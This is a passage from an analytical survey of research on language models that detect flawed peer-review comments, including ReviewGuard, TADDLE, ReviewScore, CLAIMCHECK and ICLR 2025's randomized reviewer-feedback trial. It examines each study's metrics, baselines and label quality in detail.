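Expert labelling is slow, but a strong model can label thousands of reviews, which can then be used to train a detector that needs less compute. *ReviewGuard* (Zhang, Mamidala and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to whole reviews, so its detectors do not identify the faulty statement. The dataset contains 24,657 reviews of 6,634 ICLR and NeurIPS papers on which one reviewer's score was at least three points from the consensus. GPT-4.1 labelled 13.11% of the reviews deficient and assigned them to six types, including superficial,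 unconstructive, overly harsh and uninformed.

GPT-4.1 apparently received only each paper's title, abstract and reviews. The "uninformed" type covers factual errors, and an abstract is rarely enough to check for them.

A detector trained on these labels also learns GPT-4.1's mistakes. If GPT-4.1 labels a harsh but accurate review deficient, the detector will learn to do the same, and the test will count that as correct because its labels also come from GPT-4.1. The reviews labelled deficient gave papers an average score of 3.74, compared with 5.37 for the rest. Zhang and colleagues take this as a finding about deficient reviewers, but it could equally mean that GPT-4.1 was more likely to label negative reviews deficient. In one published example, GPT-4.1 labelled deficient a review that asks whether the owner of a Google Drive link is the author, which seems a reasonable question at a conference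 where authors must stay anonymous.

The human check was limited. An undergraduate and a graduate student assessed 100 reviews with a kappa of 0.49. Zhang and colleagues then revised the instructions and GPT-4.1's prompt, and kappa rose to 0.88 on another 100 reviews. They say this validates GPT-4.1's labels, but they describe both kappas as agreement between raters and don't separately report how often GPT-4.1 matched the students. At a base rate of 13%, a random sample of 100 reviews would contain only about 13 deficient ones, too few to test six types of deficiency.

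GPT-4.1 wrote 46,438 synthetic reviews, six deficient and one sound for each paper, to give the detectors more deficient examples to learn from. The table shows how training on them affected the detection of deficient reviews among real ones.

| Detector | F1, trained on real reviews | F1, trained on real and synthetic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 70.7% |
| SciBERT | 64.6% | 61.9% |
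| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.0% | 57.6% |

These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for deficient reviews and the F1 for sound ones, so a detector that flags nothing still gets about 47%. Qwen's averages imply that it found about 35% of the deficient reviews and that about 71% of its flags were right, which gives an F1 of about 47% on deficient reviews alone. Naming the type of defect was harder, and the best detector reached a macro F1 of 32.5%.

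Detectors trained and tested on the mixture of real and synthetic reviews scored up to 95%, but this is weak evidence that they can find defects. Six in seven synthetic reviews are deficient and most real ones aren't, so a detector that only recognised synthetic text and called all of it deficient would be right about 86% of the time.

### Looking in the paper first

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, gave their detector access to the paper under review. Four models wrote all 1,800 reviews in their dataset, covering 50 ICLR 2025 papers under nine sets of instructions. Six of those sets told the model to introduce a particular defect, such as misreading figures. Eighteen experts labelled the defects they found, regardless of what the model had been told to do. The six labels were information error, carelessness, unsubstantiated claims, lack of constructiveness, bias and hostility.

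TADDLE is an agent, meaning a language model that decides which tools to call and in what order. Its tools are prompts to the same model, Qwen3-30B, with different instructions and access to different material. The main model sees only the review and the abstract. Suppose the review of the invented spam filter paper says "The authors test on a single dataset" and elsewhere suggests timing both filters on one computer. The main model might then make the following calls.

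| Call | Question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| TRANSFORM | Is the review biased or hostile? | No |
| VERIFY | Does the paper support the claim? | Factual error, high confidence, with a quotation naming three datasets |
| CORRECT | What sort of error is it? | Wrong description of the experiments |
| COMPLETE | Does the review offer usable suggestions? | Yes, the timing test |
| INTEGRATE | What is the verdict on the review? | Deficient: information error |

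The agent's instructions let it name an information error only if VERIFY has found one. But INTEGRATE, a separate 9-billion-parameter model that Duan and Li trained on expert labels, makes the final decision and may overrule the other tools. It returns a verdict without reasons, and the agent writes the explanation afterwards, so the quotation in the explanation may not be what decided the verdict. The tools also work from summaries of the appendices, which could easily omit a short but decisive result.

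Duan and Li tested TADDLE on 90 reviews written by a model whose reviews they had left out of the training data. Experts had labelled 28 of the 90 deficient. For comparison, Duan and Li also prompted four models directly, giving each seven worked examples. All figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TADDLE | 90.0 | 74.8 | 82.3 |
| GLM 4.7, prompted | 65.6 | 78.6 | 58.7 |
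| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 77.8 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, prompted | 65.6 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 57.8 | 60.7 | 47.2 |
| TADDLE with an untrained INTEGRATE | 38.4 | 92.9 | 47.1 |
| Flagging everything | 31.1 | 100 | 47.5 |

TADDLE's F1 is higher than the 75% that one expert scored against another on 90 reviews. But the comparison with plain prompting mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of training. INTEGRATE was trained on 1,080 reviews labelled by experts and 2,705 labelled by an earlier version of itself. Without that training, the system did no better than flagging everything, even with all the evidence from the tools.

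Duan and Li did not test a trained INTEGRATE with no tools. The closest comparison is Longformer, an older and much smaller model that they trained on the same task without tools. Its F1 was 66.1%, and TADDLE's lead over it on 90 reviews was not statistically significant.

Removing TRANSFORM, the tool that checks tone and bias, lowered F1 by 14 points, and removing VERIFY instead lowered it by 8. These differences may be mostly noise. Switching off searches of outside literature lowered F1 by 13 points and the number of correct verdicts by about eight, but at the reported average rate the agent would have made only about four such searches over the whole test set. Something other than the missing searches must have changed several of the verdicts.

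TADDLE was much weaker at naming the defects. Its F1 over all the labels was 48%, compared with 40% for the best prompted model. The experts also agreed much more on some labels than on others. Their kappa was 0.94 for hostility, which is visible in the review itself, but 0.38 for information errors and 0.19 for carelessness, though the last figure is based on very few cases. Information errors and carelessness may be hard to label partly because they overlap, much as misunderstandings and oversights do in ReviewCritique. For example, "The authors test on a single dataset" could be an information error or carelessness.

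### Sorting comments by what they judge

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) draws a simpler distinction, using 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It separates comments that assess a paper's claims or methods from comments that judge how valuable its contribution is. For example, "The ablations don't report variance" would be an assessment, and "the gains are marginal" would be a value judgement. A judge model might be able to check many of the assessments against the paper, but few of the value judgements.

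Three open models labelled every comment three times, and a vote decided each label. They classed 80.5% of comments as assessments, 17.4% as value judgements and the rest as neither. Value judgements made up 34.5% of the comments under "strengths" but only 12.2% of those under "weaknesses", which makes it easier to check criticisms.

Both shares may be too high. In a separate set of 470 comments, the models found 75 value judgements, while a majority vote of five people found 51. Among the 189 weaknesses in that set, the models found 14 value judgements and the people found one.

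Na and Kim conclude that models can reliably sort comments into these two kinds, but that people should confirm any finer label. The average kappa between models was 0.76 on the basic sorting, 0.58 on whether an assessment addresses a specific claim in the paper, and 0.33 on whether a value judgement gives explicit evidence. That last question is close to what a judge must decide before calling a criticism unsupported. Na and Kim had no human labels for it, so the models may have disagreed because they judge it poorly or because people would disagree on it too. Their "automation boundary" also concerns only what kind of comment a reviewer has made. The models saw each paper's abstract but not its full text, and were not asked whether the comments were correct.

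## Checking the premises behind a criticism (ReviewScore, 2025)

A judge model that gives a statement a single verdict has trouble when the statement contains several claims. Suppose a reviewer of the invented spam filter paper writes, "The two filters ran on different computers and the authors test on a single dataset, so the speed claim fails." The filters did run on different computers, but the paper uses three datasets. One expert might call the criticism sound because the different computers are enough to undermine the speed claim. Another might call it wrong because one of its two claims about the paper is false. Both experts have read the paper correctly, so rereading it won't settle their disagreement.

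In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked three graduate students to rate the reviews of ten ICLR submissions. The students' ratings diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or took a false premise for granted, because each student had to decide which parts mattered most. Ryu and colleagues therefore used premise decomposition, which means writing out every claim a criticism asserts or presupposes and checking each separately.

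### Misinformed points

ReviewScore divides reviews into points, each a weakness or question that makes sense on its own. A point is "misinformed" if it is

- a question that the paper already answers, or
- a weakness that is incorrect or contains an incorrect premise.

ReviewScore defines defects more narrowly than ReviewCritique defines "deficient". In the trial, when one of the three students called a point out of scope, minor or unclear, the other two usually disagreed. At least two students usually agreed about answerable questions and misunderstandings, so Ryu and colleagues kept only those defects.

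In the full study, annotators found 26.4% of questions and 15.2% of weaknesses misinformed. These rates are much higher than the 6.27% of sentences found deficient in ReviewCritique, but those sentences include summaries and praise. In ReviewScore, one false premise is enough to make a whole criticism misinformed.

The rule for questions can be harsh. One reviewer asked whether ReAct, a technique in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions, could sample several attempts and take the majority action. Two annotators thought the paper probably answered this and the third was sure it didn't, so the question counted as misinformed. According to the output of two Claude models, the paper combines ReAct with another technique that uses majority voting, but does not apply voting to ReAct itself. This reading seems at least as defensible as the official label.

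### Rebuilding the argument

Ryu and colleagues call a weakness a "claim" if it gives no reasons and an "argument" if it does. They decompose only the arguments, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 to rewrite each one in up to ten attempts. For the criticism of the spam filter paper, the procedure might go as follows.

1. The model picks out the conclusion (the speed claim fails) and the reviewer's stated reasons.
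2. With the paper in front of it, the model writes a full argument and adds any unstated premises that the conclusion needs:
   - P1: The two filters ran on different computers.
   - P2: The authors test on a single dataset.
   - P3: If the filters ran on different computers and the authors test on a single dataset, the speed claim fails.
   - Conclusion: The speed claim fails.
3. It translates the argument into logic. With D for "different computers", S for "single dataset" and F for "the speed claim fails", the premises are D, S and (D ∧ S) → F, and the conclusion is F. The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".
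4. A program called a solver looks for a case in which all the premises are true and F is false. There isn't one, because D and S together trigger P3, which forces F to be true. The argument is therefore valid. If the solver had found such a case, or if the conclusion had been slipped in as a premise, the model would have gone back to step 2.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they faithfully represent the original criticism. If they don't, it returns to step 2 with an explanation of what is wrong.

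The solver doesn't read the paper. It shows only that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, and P2 is false.

The feedback greatly improved the reconstructions. When the model had only one attempt, 37% of its reconstructions passed both checks, and human annotators rated their faithfulness at 2.9 out of 5 on average. With feedback, 94% passed and the average rating was 4.5. Each argument took about three rounds on average.

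The judge still has to decide how much a criticism matters, but does so when assessing premises such as P3, which state what would follow from the facts. Under the scoring instructions, the judge assumes that the "if" part of such a premise is true and assesses the rest. For P3, that means deciding whether these faults would be enough to defeat the speed claim.

If P3 said "or" instead of "and", P1 and P3 would prove the conclusion without P2. The model is instructed to remove premises that the proof doesn't need, so it could remove P2, the false statement about the dataset, before anyone checked it.

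Something like this seems to have happened in one of the published examples, which concerns a paper on least-to-most prompting, a technique in which a model breaks a problem into simpler ones. The reviewer complained that the paper does not show whether the model can break down unfamiliar questions, and does not explain how the model combines the partial answers. The final reconstruction asserts only the first complaint. Ryu and colleagues describe it as faithful, although their criteria require every explicit premise. If the reviewer was wrong about the second complaint, checking this reconstruction would not reveal the error.

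### Combining the premise scores

A judge then scores each premise from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Before scoring, it chooses what to check the premise against, which can be the paper, general knowledge from before the paper's publication, or another paper. It also gives the premise a weight from 0 (trivially true) to 2 (not trivial). The scores for the spam filter criticism might look like this:

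| Premise | Truth score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| P1: different computers | 5 | 2 |
| P2: single dataset | 1 | 2 |
| P3: if both, the speed claim fails | 4 | 1 |

Ryu and colleagues combine such scores in two ways. One is logical conjunction, which treats a premise as true if it scores 3 or more, and an argument as true only if all its premises are true. P2 scores 1, so the criticism counts as misinformed.

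The other method is a weighted average:

score = Σ(weight × truth score) / Σ(weight) = (2 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 3.2

This is slightly on the true side of the scale's midpoint, so the same premise scores can lead to opposite verdicts depending on whether they are combined by conjunction or averaged. Conjunction requires every premise to be true, so misjudging a single premise can cause a sound criticism to be rejected. Averaging reduces the effect of such a mistake, but it can also let several true premises outweigh a false one.

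Neither method measures how important a premise is to the criticism. Ryu and colleagues found importance too hard to measure, so they used triviality instead. P1 and P2 therefore have equal weight, even if an area chair would think the different computers settle the matter. Somebody also had to choose the fixed rule that turns premise scores into a verdict. The rule makes the verdict consistent, but the two experts who disagreed about the whole criticism could agree on every premise score and still disagree about the verdict.

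### How well the models agreed with people

Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They worked in five groups of three, and each group chose eight papers in its own area. The three members scored every point independently, and the median became the expert label. The main set has 573 points and 1,521 premises, and a pilot study on five more papers brings the totals to 657 points and 1,748 premises.

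After annotators rechecked disputed items, the groups' median agreement was 0.489 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for more than two raters. The median was 0.301 in an earlier draft of the study. Agreement ranged from 0.254 to 0.663 across groups. Ryu and colleagues traced most disagreements to annotators who knew less about the papers' topics.

Some of the selected papers later became famous, such as ReAct and LoRA, a way of fine-tuning language models with less compute. Annotators who knew how successful these methods had been may have judged their early critics too harshly, which would make the labels less reliable. The models' training data probably also included many of the papers, and perhaps their public reviews.

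The table shows how well eight judge models matched the expert labels. The first figure in each cell is F1 in percent, calculated with logical conjunction for arguments. The second is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares scores on the five-point scale and uses the weighted average for arguments. Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing 1 with 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing 4 with 5.

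| Judge model | Claims | Arguments | Questions | All points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16 / 0.16 | 46 / 0.26 | 58 / 0.41 | 46 / 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 / 0.17 | 40 / 0.27 | 58 / 0.43 | 45 / 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0.09 | 33 / 0.24 | 48 / 0.29 | 39 / 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 13 / 0.02 | 48 / 0.35 | 56 / 0.34 | 48 / 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 / 0.17 | 47 / 0.40 | 52 / 0.27 | 46 / 0.38 |
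| Qwen3-235B | 23 / 0.14 | 41 / 0.15 | 54 / 0.24 | 45 / 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 / 0.10 | 34 / 0.11 | 51 / 0.25 | 42 / 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 / 0.18 | 30 / 0.18 | 53 / 0.19 | 38 / 0.30 |
| Flagging everything | 11 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 42 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

Annotators found 5.9% of claims, 17.7% of arguments and 26.4% of questions misinformed, or 17.8% of points overall. The bottom row uses these shares to calculate the baseline scores for flagging every point. Most models clearly beat this baseline overall, with an F1 between 40% and 50% and a kappa between 0.3 and 0.4, but DeepSeek-V3 does no better than the baseline on arguments.

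Ryu and colleagues note that their best F1 is more than twice the 22% that Du and colleagues reported for ReviewCritique. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because misinformed points are about three times as common in ReviewScore as deficient sentences are in ReviewCritique. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 30% on ReviewScore and only 12% on ReviewCritique.

The low scores for claims are based on very little data. Only about five of the 87 claims (5.9%) are deficient, so one more correct flag can raise recall by about twenty points. The near-zero kappas for some models are better evidence of a problem, because kappa uses the scores for all 87 claims.

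For arguments, the published recall figures fit a total of 46 misinformed cases. This is fewer than 17.7% of the 365 arguments in the main set (about 65), probably because annotators skipped the premises of reconstructions they considered unfaithful. The figures imply that GPT-5 flagged 62 arguments, 26 of them correctly; Gemini flagged 87, 31 of them correctly; and GPT-4o flagged 20, 11 of them correctly. GPT-4o had a low F1 but the highest precision, at 55%, so an area chair who wanted only a few flags to check might prefer it.

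The models received the text and tables of the main paper but no figures or appendices. Ryu and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, arguing that the task depends more on evidence than on long chains of thought. Song and colleagues later found that restricting reasoning in this way had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's performance on ReviewScore's arguments but reduced it to chance on statements from ReviewCritique.

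### Does checking premises work better?

Ryu and colleagues also had the models and annotators judge each argument as a whole. Gemini's F1 for arguments was 13.7% with this holistic judgement and 46.6% with premise scoring, and its kappa rose from 0.124 to 0.402. Ryu and colleagues take such gains as proof that premise scoring is effective.

The comparison changes the expert labels along with the method. The model has to match the annotators' scores for whole arguments under holistic judgement, but the combination of their premise scores under premise scoring. The result is still useful because it shows that people and models agree more about premises than about whole arguments, but it doesn't show that breaking an argument into premises would help a model predict what experts think of the whole.

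Part of the rise in F1 may also occur because an argument with several premises is more likely to contain an error than a single premise is. Suppose 5% of premises are false and every argument has four, with errors spread at random. About 19% of arguments would then contain at least one false premise. A judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of 10% on premises and 31% on arguments. In the earlier draft, Gemini's F1 similarly rose from 34.9% on single premises to 44.7% after combining them, although combining adds no new information about the paper.

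Kappa corrects for chance, so its rise is somewhat better evidence. But averaging several premise scores also cancels some of the model's and annotators' random errors, which can raise agreement. And since most of the human scores are 4 or 5, kappa is a poor measure of how many false criticisms a model would catch.

Neither measure counts mistakes in the reconstruction, because the people and the models scored the same premises, which Claude had written. If Claude left out a reviewer's false statement, the people and the models would both miss it and still agree.

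A fairer test would compare both methods using the same labels. Song and colleagues later did this with premise-based labels and found that a less compute-intensive form of premise checking was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 judging whole comments. Reducing compute matters because ReviewScore's arguments have about four premises each, so a large model has to process the paper about four times per argument.

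Splitting a criticism into its premises can make a flag easier to check, even if it does not improve accuracy. An area chair can check a premise such as "The authors test on a single dataset" against the paper more quickly than they can work out why a model flagged the whole criticism.

### What the authors' response adds

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' response to the review raised its overall F1 from 44.8% to 49.8%. In the earlier draft, which has somewhat different scores, F1 rose by 12 points for arguments but by less than one point for questions and claims.

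Author responses often point to the passage that contradicts a criticism, and they can describe appendices that the model did not receive. But the annotators could also read the discussion between authors and reviewers. If the authors' objections influenced the expert labels, some of the improvement may come from the model and the annotators relying on the same source.

### Why the models and people disagreed

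Every model except GPT-4o flagged more points than the annotators did, and Gemini flagged about twice as many. Ryu and colleagues found that in nearly all the disagreements on arguments and questions, the model had either misunderstood something or given a score that only a minority of annotators shared. In the ReAct case, the model agreed with one of the three annotators, so its answer may not be wrong even though it counts as an error.

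Models made some mistakes by reading too literally. A reviewer wrote that a method used the prompt "let's do this step by step", and all three annotators marked the premise as definitely true. Claude Sonnet 4 scored it 2, or probably false, because the paper's prompt is "Let's think step by step". The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified the same difference but still gave it a 5. Ryu and colleagues found that the newer model misunderstood fewer points but overanalysed more of them.

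For claims, 36% of the disagreements arose because the reviewer had made a value judgement or given no reasons. For example, one reviewer called a paper's findings "somewhat trivial". The annotators scored this claim 3, 4 and 4, while both Claude models scored it 2 and listed the paper's contributions. Decomposition can't help with a claim like this because the reviewer gave no reasons to decompose.

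### Linking a criticism to the claim it disputes

Another way to break down a criticism is to find the statements in the paper that it directly disputes. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) do this for each weakness in *CLAIMCHECK*, and call these statements "target claims". If the spam filter paper states that the new filter takes half the time, that sentence is the target of the complaint about different computers.

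The dataset covers 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2023 and 2024. Ou and colleagues used rejected papers because the public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. Annotators found 168 weaknesses that seemed to dispute something in the paper, and linked 120 of them to at least one target claim.

Identifying the claim that a criticism targets helps an area chair see how much the criticism matters. The complaint about computers threatens the paper's main result, whereas a minor complaint may threaten nothing that the authors claimed. ReviewScore checks whether the reviewer's premises are true but doesn't separately measure how much of the paper they put at risk. CLAIMCHECK leaves out complaints about omissions when they don't dispute a specific claim, so it could exclude a reviewer's false complaint about a missing experiment, a common factual error that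 ReviewScore can catch.

Finding the target was hard for people too. In a pilot with five annotators, the F1 between two annotators' choices of claims averaged only 28.5% when the choices had to match exactly. All four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1) agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another.

Ou and colleagues also asked for a rating of how well founded each weakness was, which is closer to what a judge model does. Krippendorff's alpha among the pilot annotators was below 0.2, so one annotator's rating predicted another's poorly. In the main dataset, only one person rated each weakness, and the best model's alpha with those ratings was about 0.3. Because the experts in the pilot agreed so little, it is difficult to call this good or bad.

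The models were much better at sorting weaknesses by type. o1's alpha with the annotator was 0.95 on whether a weakness concerned novelty. Ou and colleagues explain that words such as "novel" often reveal the answer, so a model can score high on this task without checking whether the criticism is right.

ReviewScore also asked the models to rewrite the weaknesses listed in reviews to make them more specific. Two people compared 20 rewrites from each model with the originals, without knowing which was which, and a tie was the most common verdict for every model. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. Its rewrites were preferred in 30% of judgements, but they changed the meaning in another 17.5%. Some rewrites removed line numbers and quotations that had shown which claim the reviewer was disputing.

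## Showing reviewers what a model flagged (the ICLR 2025 trial)

The studies above compared models' verdicts with expert labels after reviewers had finished their work. In October and November 2024, ICLR tested what happens when reviewers see a model's objections while they can still change their reviews. The trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for automatic feedback. The system judged statements in reviews, unlike the model in AAAI's 2026 pilot, which wrote its own reviews.

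### What the system looked for

The system looked for three kinds of problem:

- vague or unsupported criticism, including claims that a paper is not novel when the reviewer names no similar work
- questions and complaints that the paper already answers
- unprofessional remarks, such as attacks on the authors' competence

If a reviewer of the invented spam filter paper wrote "Similar filters already exist", the system would ask which ones are closest and how they differ from the paper's. If the reviewer wrote "The authors test on a single dataset", it would quote the passage that names three datasets and ask whether that resolves the concern. Its instructions required it to quote the paper exactly in such cases and to make no comment if it was uncertain. They also required it to skip summaries and praise, so it could not have caught the undeserved compliments that judge models missed in ReviewCritique.

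Thakkar and colleagues found that one model call was not enough to produce good feedback in the right format, so they used five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, each with its own instructions.

1. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review, and each listed problematic statements with a suggestion for each.
2. An "aggregator" merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A "critic" checked the quotations and factual claims against the paper, and deleted suggestions that were wrong, superficial or nitpicking.
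4. A "formatter" arranged the rest as pairs of reviewer comment and feedback.

The feedback then had to pass four automatic tests, which also used language models. It had to offer a suggestion and not just praise, address the reviewer and not the authors, add something to what the reviewer had written, and follow the format. If it failed any of them, the system started over. After a second failure, the reviewer received no feedback.

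All four tests check the form of the feedback, so a polite, well-formatted suggestion that misreads the paper would pass them. Only the critic checked whether the feedback was true, and the critic was the same model that had drafted the feedback.

### What changed

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of a paper's reviews for feedback in the first group, a random half in the second and all of them in the third. In total, they selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as controls. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted its feedback, usually three or four items. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

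Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on 829 failed the tests twice. This means 15.7% of the selected reviews received no feedback. Thakkar and colleagues report 7.9%, but that is the percentage of all reviews at the conference.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly prompted many revisions.

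| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review before the authors saw it | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' response, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of the reviewer's reply, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Reviewers who edited a score before the authors responded | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who edited a score afterwards | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The last row compares papers that had no selected reviews with papers that had at least one. The difference is not statistically significant, and the average scores did not change more in one group than in the other.

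Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. They also raised most of their scores more during the discussion with the authors than reviewers who had not revised. The difference in scores is weak evidence of the feedback's effect, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted early revised more often, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The average review grew by 14 words more than in the control group, and the average author response was 48 words longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer responses as a sign that authors and reviewers were more engaged. Authors may also have written more because reviewers asked them for more, so the added length could reflect extra work for authors rather than a better discussion.

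### Were the revised reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's summary of the trial by Zou and Thakkar, describes this as feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. That claim is too broad, because the 100 reviews came only from reviewers who had received three or four feedback items and acted on more than 60% of them. Nearly three quarters of the reviews that received feedback did not change.

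Evaluators who don't know which version of a review came first can still see which is longer, and people tend to rate long reviews highly. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews from the 2022 NeurIPS conference with repetition and other useless text, to nearly three times their length. They randomly gave 458 reviewers and area chairs either an original or a padded version. Participants scored the padded reviews 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale and also rated them as better supported.

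This bias probably explains only part of the 89%. The ICLR revisions were much shorter, and a researcher who compares two versions of a review can see what the new words add. Some revisions added a good deal. For example, one reviewer had complained only that a paper's theorems needed a strong assumption. After the system asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited earlier work that didn't need the assumption and asked the authors to discuss how difficult it would be to avoid it.

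But revising a review may improve it even without feedback. Reviewers in the control group revised 2,103 reviews without feedback, and a blind comparison of the original and revised versions would have shown how often those revisions were improvements. Comparing random reviews from the two groups would have been even better, because it would have measured the policy's effect on the conference as a whole.

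Before the trial, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues promised an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024). The 2025 paper reports no results from the survey, so it is hard to know whether submitting authors found the revised reviews more useful.

### Were the flags right?

Feedback can improve a review even when the model was wrong to object, because a reviewer who has to defend a sound criticism may explain it better. Improved reviews therefore don't show that the flags were right, and the trial provides very little separate evidence on that question. No experts labelled the flagged statements, so there is no precision or recall to compare with the earlier studies.

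The closest substitute for a measure of precision is how often reviewers followed the suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 compare the original and revised reviews. It counted 12,222 of the 69,836 feedback items, under 18%, as incorporated, and its answers matched a person's on 92% of the 222 items that the person also labelled. The count is probably about right, but it doesn't measure precision, because reviewers may ignore correct flags or act on mistaken ones.

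Two published examples show that uptake and correctness are only loosely connected. A reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The flag seems to have been right, but the reviewer replaced an answered question with a new request. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This counts as incorporation, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer thought the original comment was deficient.

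The trial provides even less evidence about factual errors. Thakkar and colleagues report that the system "rarely chose to comment on content misunderstandings", because it had to be certain and supply a quotation. In most of its feedback, the system asked reviewers for more detail, and in nearly half of all items it asked them to clarify a concern about the paper's methods.

The system may have flagged too much. Thakkar and colleagues had refined the prompts on 50 reviews picked for being poor, so they couldn't tell from that set how often it would flag problems in a good review. In the trial, it found nothing to improve in only 12% of the selected reviews, whereas 28% of the reviews in ReviewCritique contained no deficient sentence. The two figures use different standards, though, since a sound statement can still benefit from more detail.

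Reviewers had mixed opinions of the feedback. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received it and interviewed nine of them. On average, respondents found the feedback only slightly relevant, and 27.5% agreed that it was inappropriate. Some described misreadings. For example, one reviewer had requested an experiment and explained why it was needed, and the system suggested asking the authors why they hadn't run it. Others called the suggestions generic or redundant.

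"Inappropriate" could mean wrong, tactless or merely unwanted, so 27.5% is not an error rate. Chen and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and 57% of them had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. The sample therefore underrepresented reviewers who ignored the feedback, and they may have thought less of it.

### Advice and filters

How many false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged statement. A reviewer who can dismiss a false flag loses some reading time. If the conference deletes flagged statements automatically, a false flag removes a sound criticism, and the flaw in the paper may go unnoticed.

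An example with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose reading a flag takes the reviewer one minute, removing a deficient statement saves the authors and the area chair 30 minutes, and losing a sound criticism does as much harm as wasting 120 minutes. Let p be the precision.

A filter deletes every flagged statement, so it does more good than harm if

30p > 120(1 − p), which means p > 80%

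With advisory flags, suppose reviewers fix half of the statements that the system correctly flags and dismiss every false flag. The advice is then worthwhile if

0.5 × 30p > 1, which means p > 7%

GPT-4's precision of about 15% in ReviewCritique would be enough for the advisory system but far too low for the filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, a filter using those flags would delete 123 reliable sentences and only 22 deficient ones.

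This advantage depends on reviewers recognising false flags. Suppose they give in to 5% of them and withdraw a sound criticism each time. Each false flag then costs another 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes on average, and the condition becomes

15p > 1 + 6(1 − p), which means p > 33%

Even a little deference therefore raises the required precision from 7% to 33%, and GPT-4's flags would no longer be precise enough. The ICLR system's suggestions were mostly requests for more detail, so following a mistaken one would usually have done less harm than this. A system that flagged reviewers' criticisms as false would be riskier.

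### Deference, extra work and reputations

Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, argue for advisory feedback because it leaves the judgement to a human expert. They say it would teach inexperienced reviewers what a good review requires and let experienced ones correct mistakes made through haste or fatigue. Even some opponents of machine-written reviews accept this use. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, insists on human expert review but suggests that journals consider automatic feedback on reviews, citing the 2026 journal version of the ICLR trial.

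Yun and colleagues acknowledge that junior reviewers may accept suggestions uncritically, lose skill over time and write more alike. They reply that revision is optional and that the model would check only the form of a reviewer's opinion, not its validity. Neither point fully answers the objection. The reviewer who pasted in the system's questions was also free to ignore them. And the system Yun and colleagues propose would look for factual errors and overlooked passages, which means judging whether some criticisms are valid.

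How reviewers use a model is also difficult to control. ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that allowed limited help from language models. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed the conference's reviewers in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, and 36.5% of respondents under that policy reported using a model in at least one way the policy explicitly disallowed.

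The feedback creates extra work for reviewers who think they have finished. Chen and colleagues' interviewees objected to reopening a completed review, and some thought further detail could wait until a paper's authors asked for it. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they were overconfident or had less to learn from the suggestions. At one minute per item, reading the trial's 69,836 items would have taken reviewers about 1,160 hours, and they ignored more than four fifths of the items. The model calls cost only around 50 cents per review.

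A false flag can also damage a reviewer's reputation if other people see it. ICLR avoided this in the trial by hiding the feedback from authors, other reviewers and area chairs, and by not using it in acceptance decisions. But area chairs most need to know which criticisms are false. Some of Chen and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to check facts for them or filter out poor reviews. Yun and colleagues would also show the feedback to area chairs, and researchers have since simulated this for factual errors. An area chair who trusts a false flag may discount a sound criticism, and the reviewer may never get to defend it.

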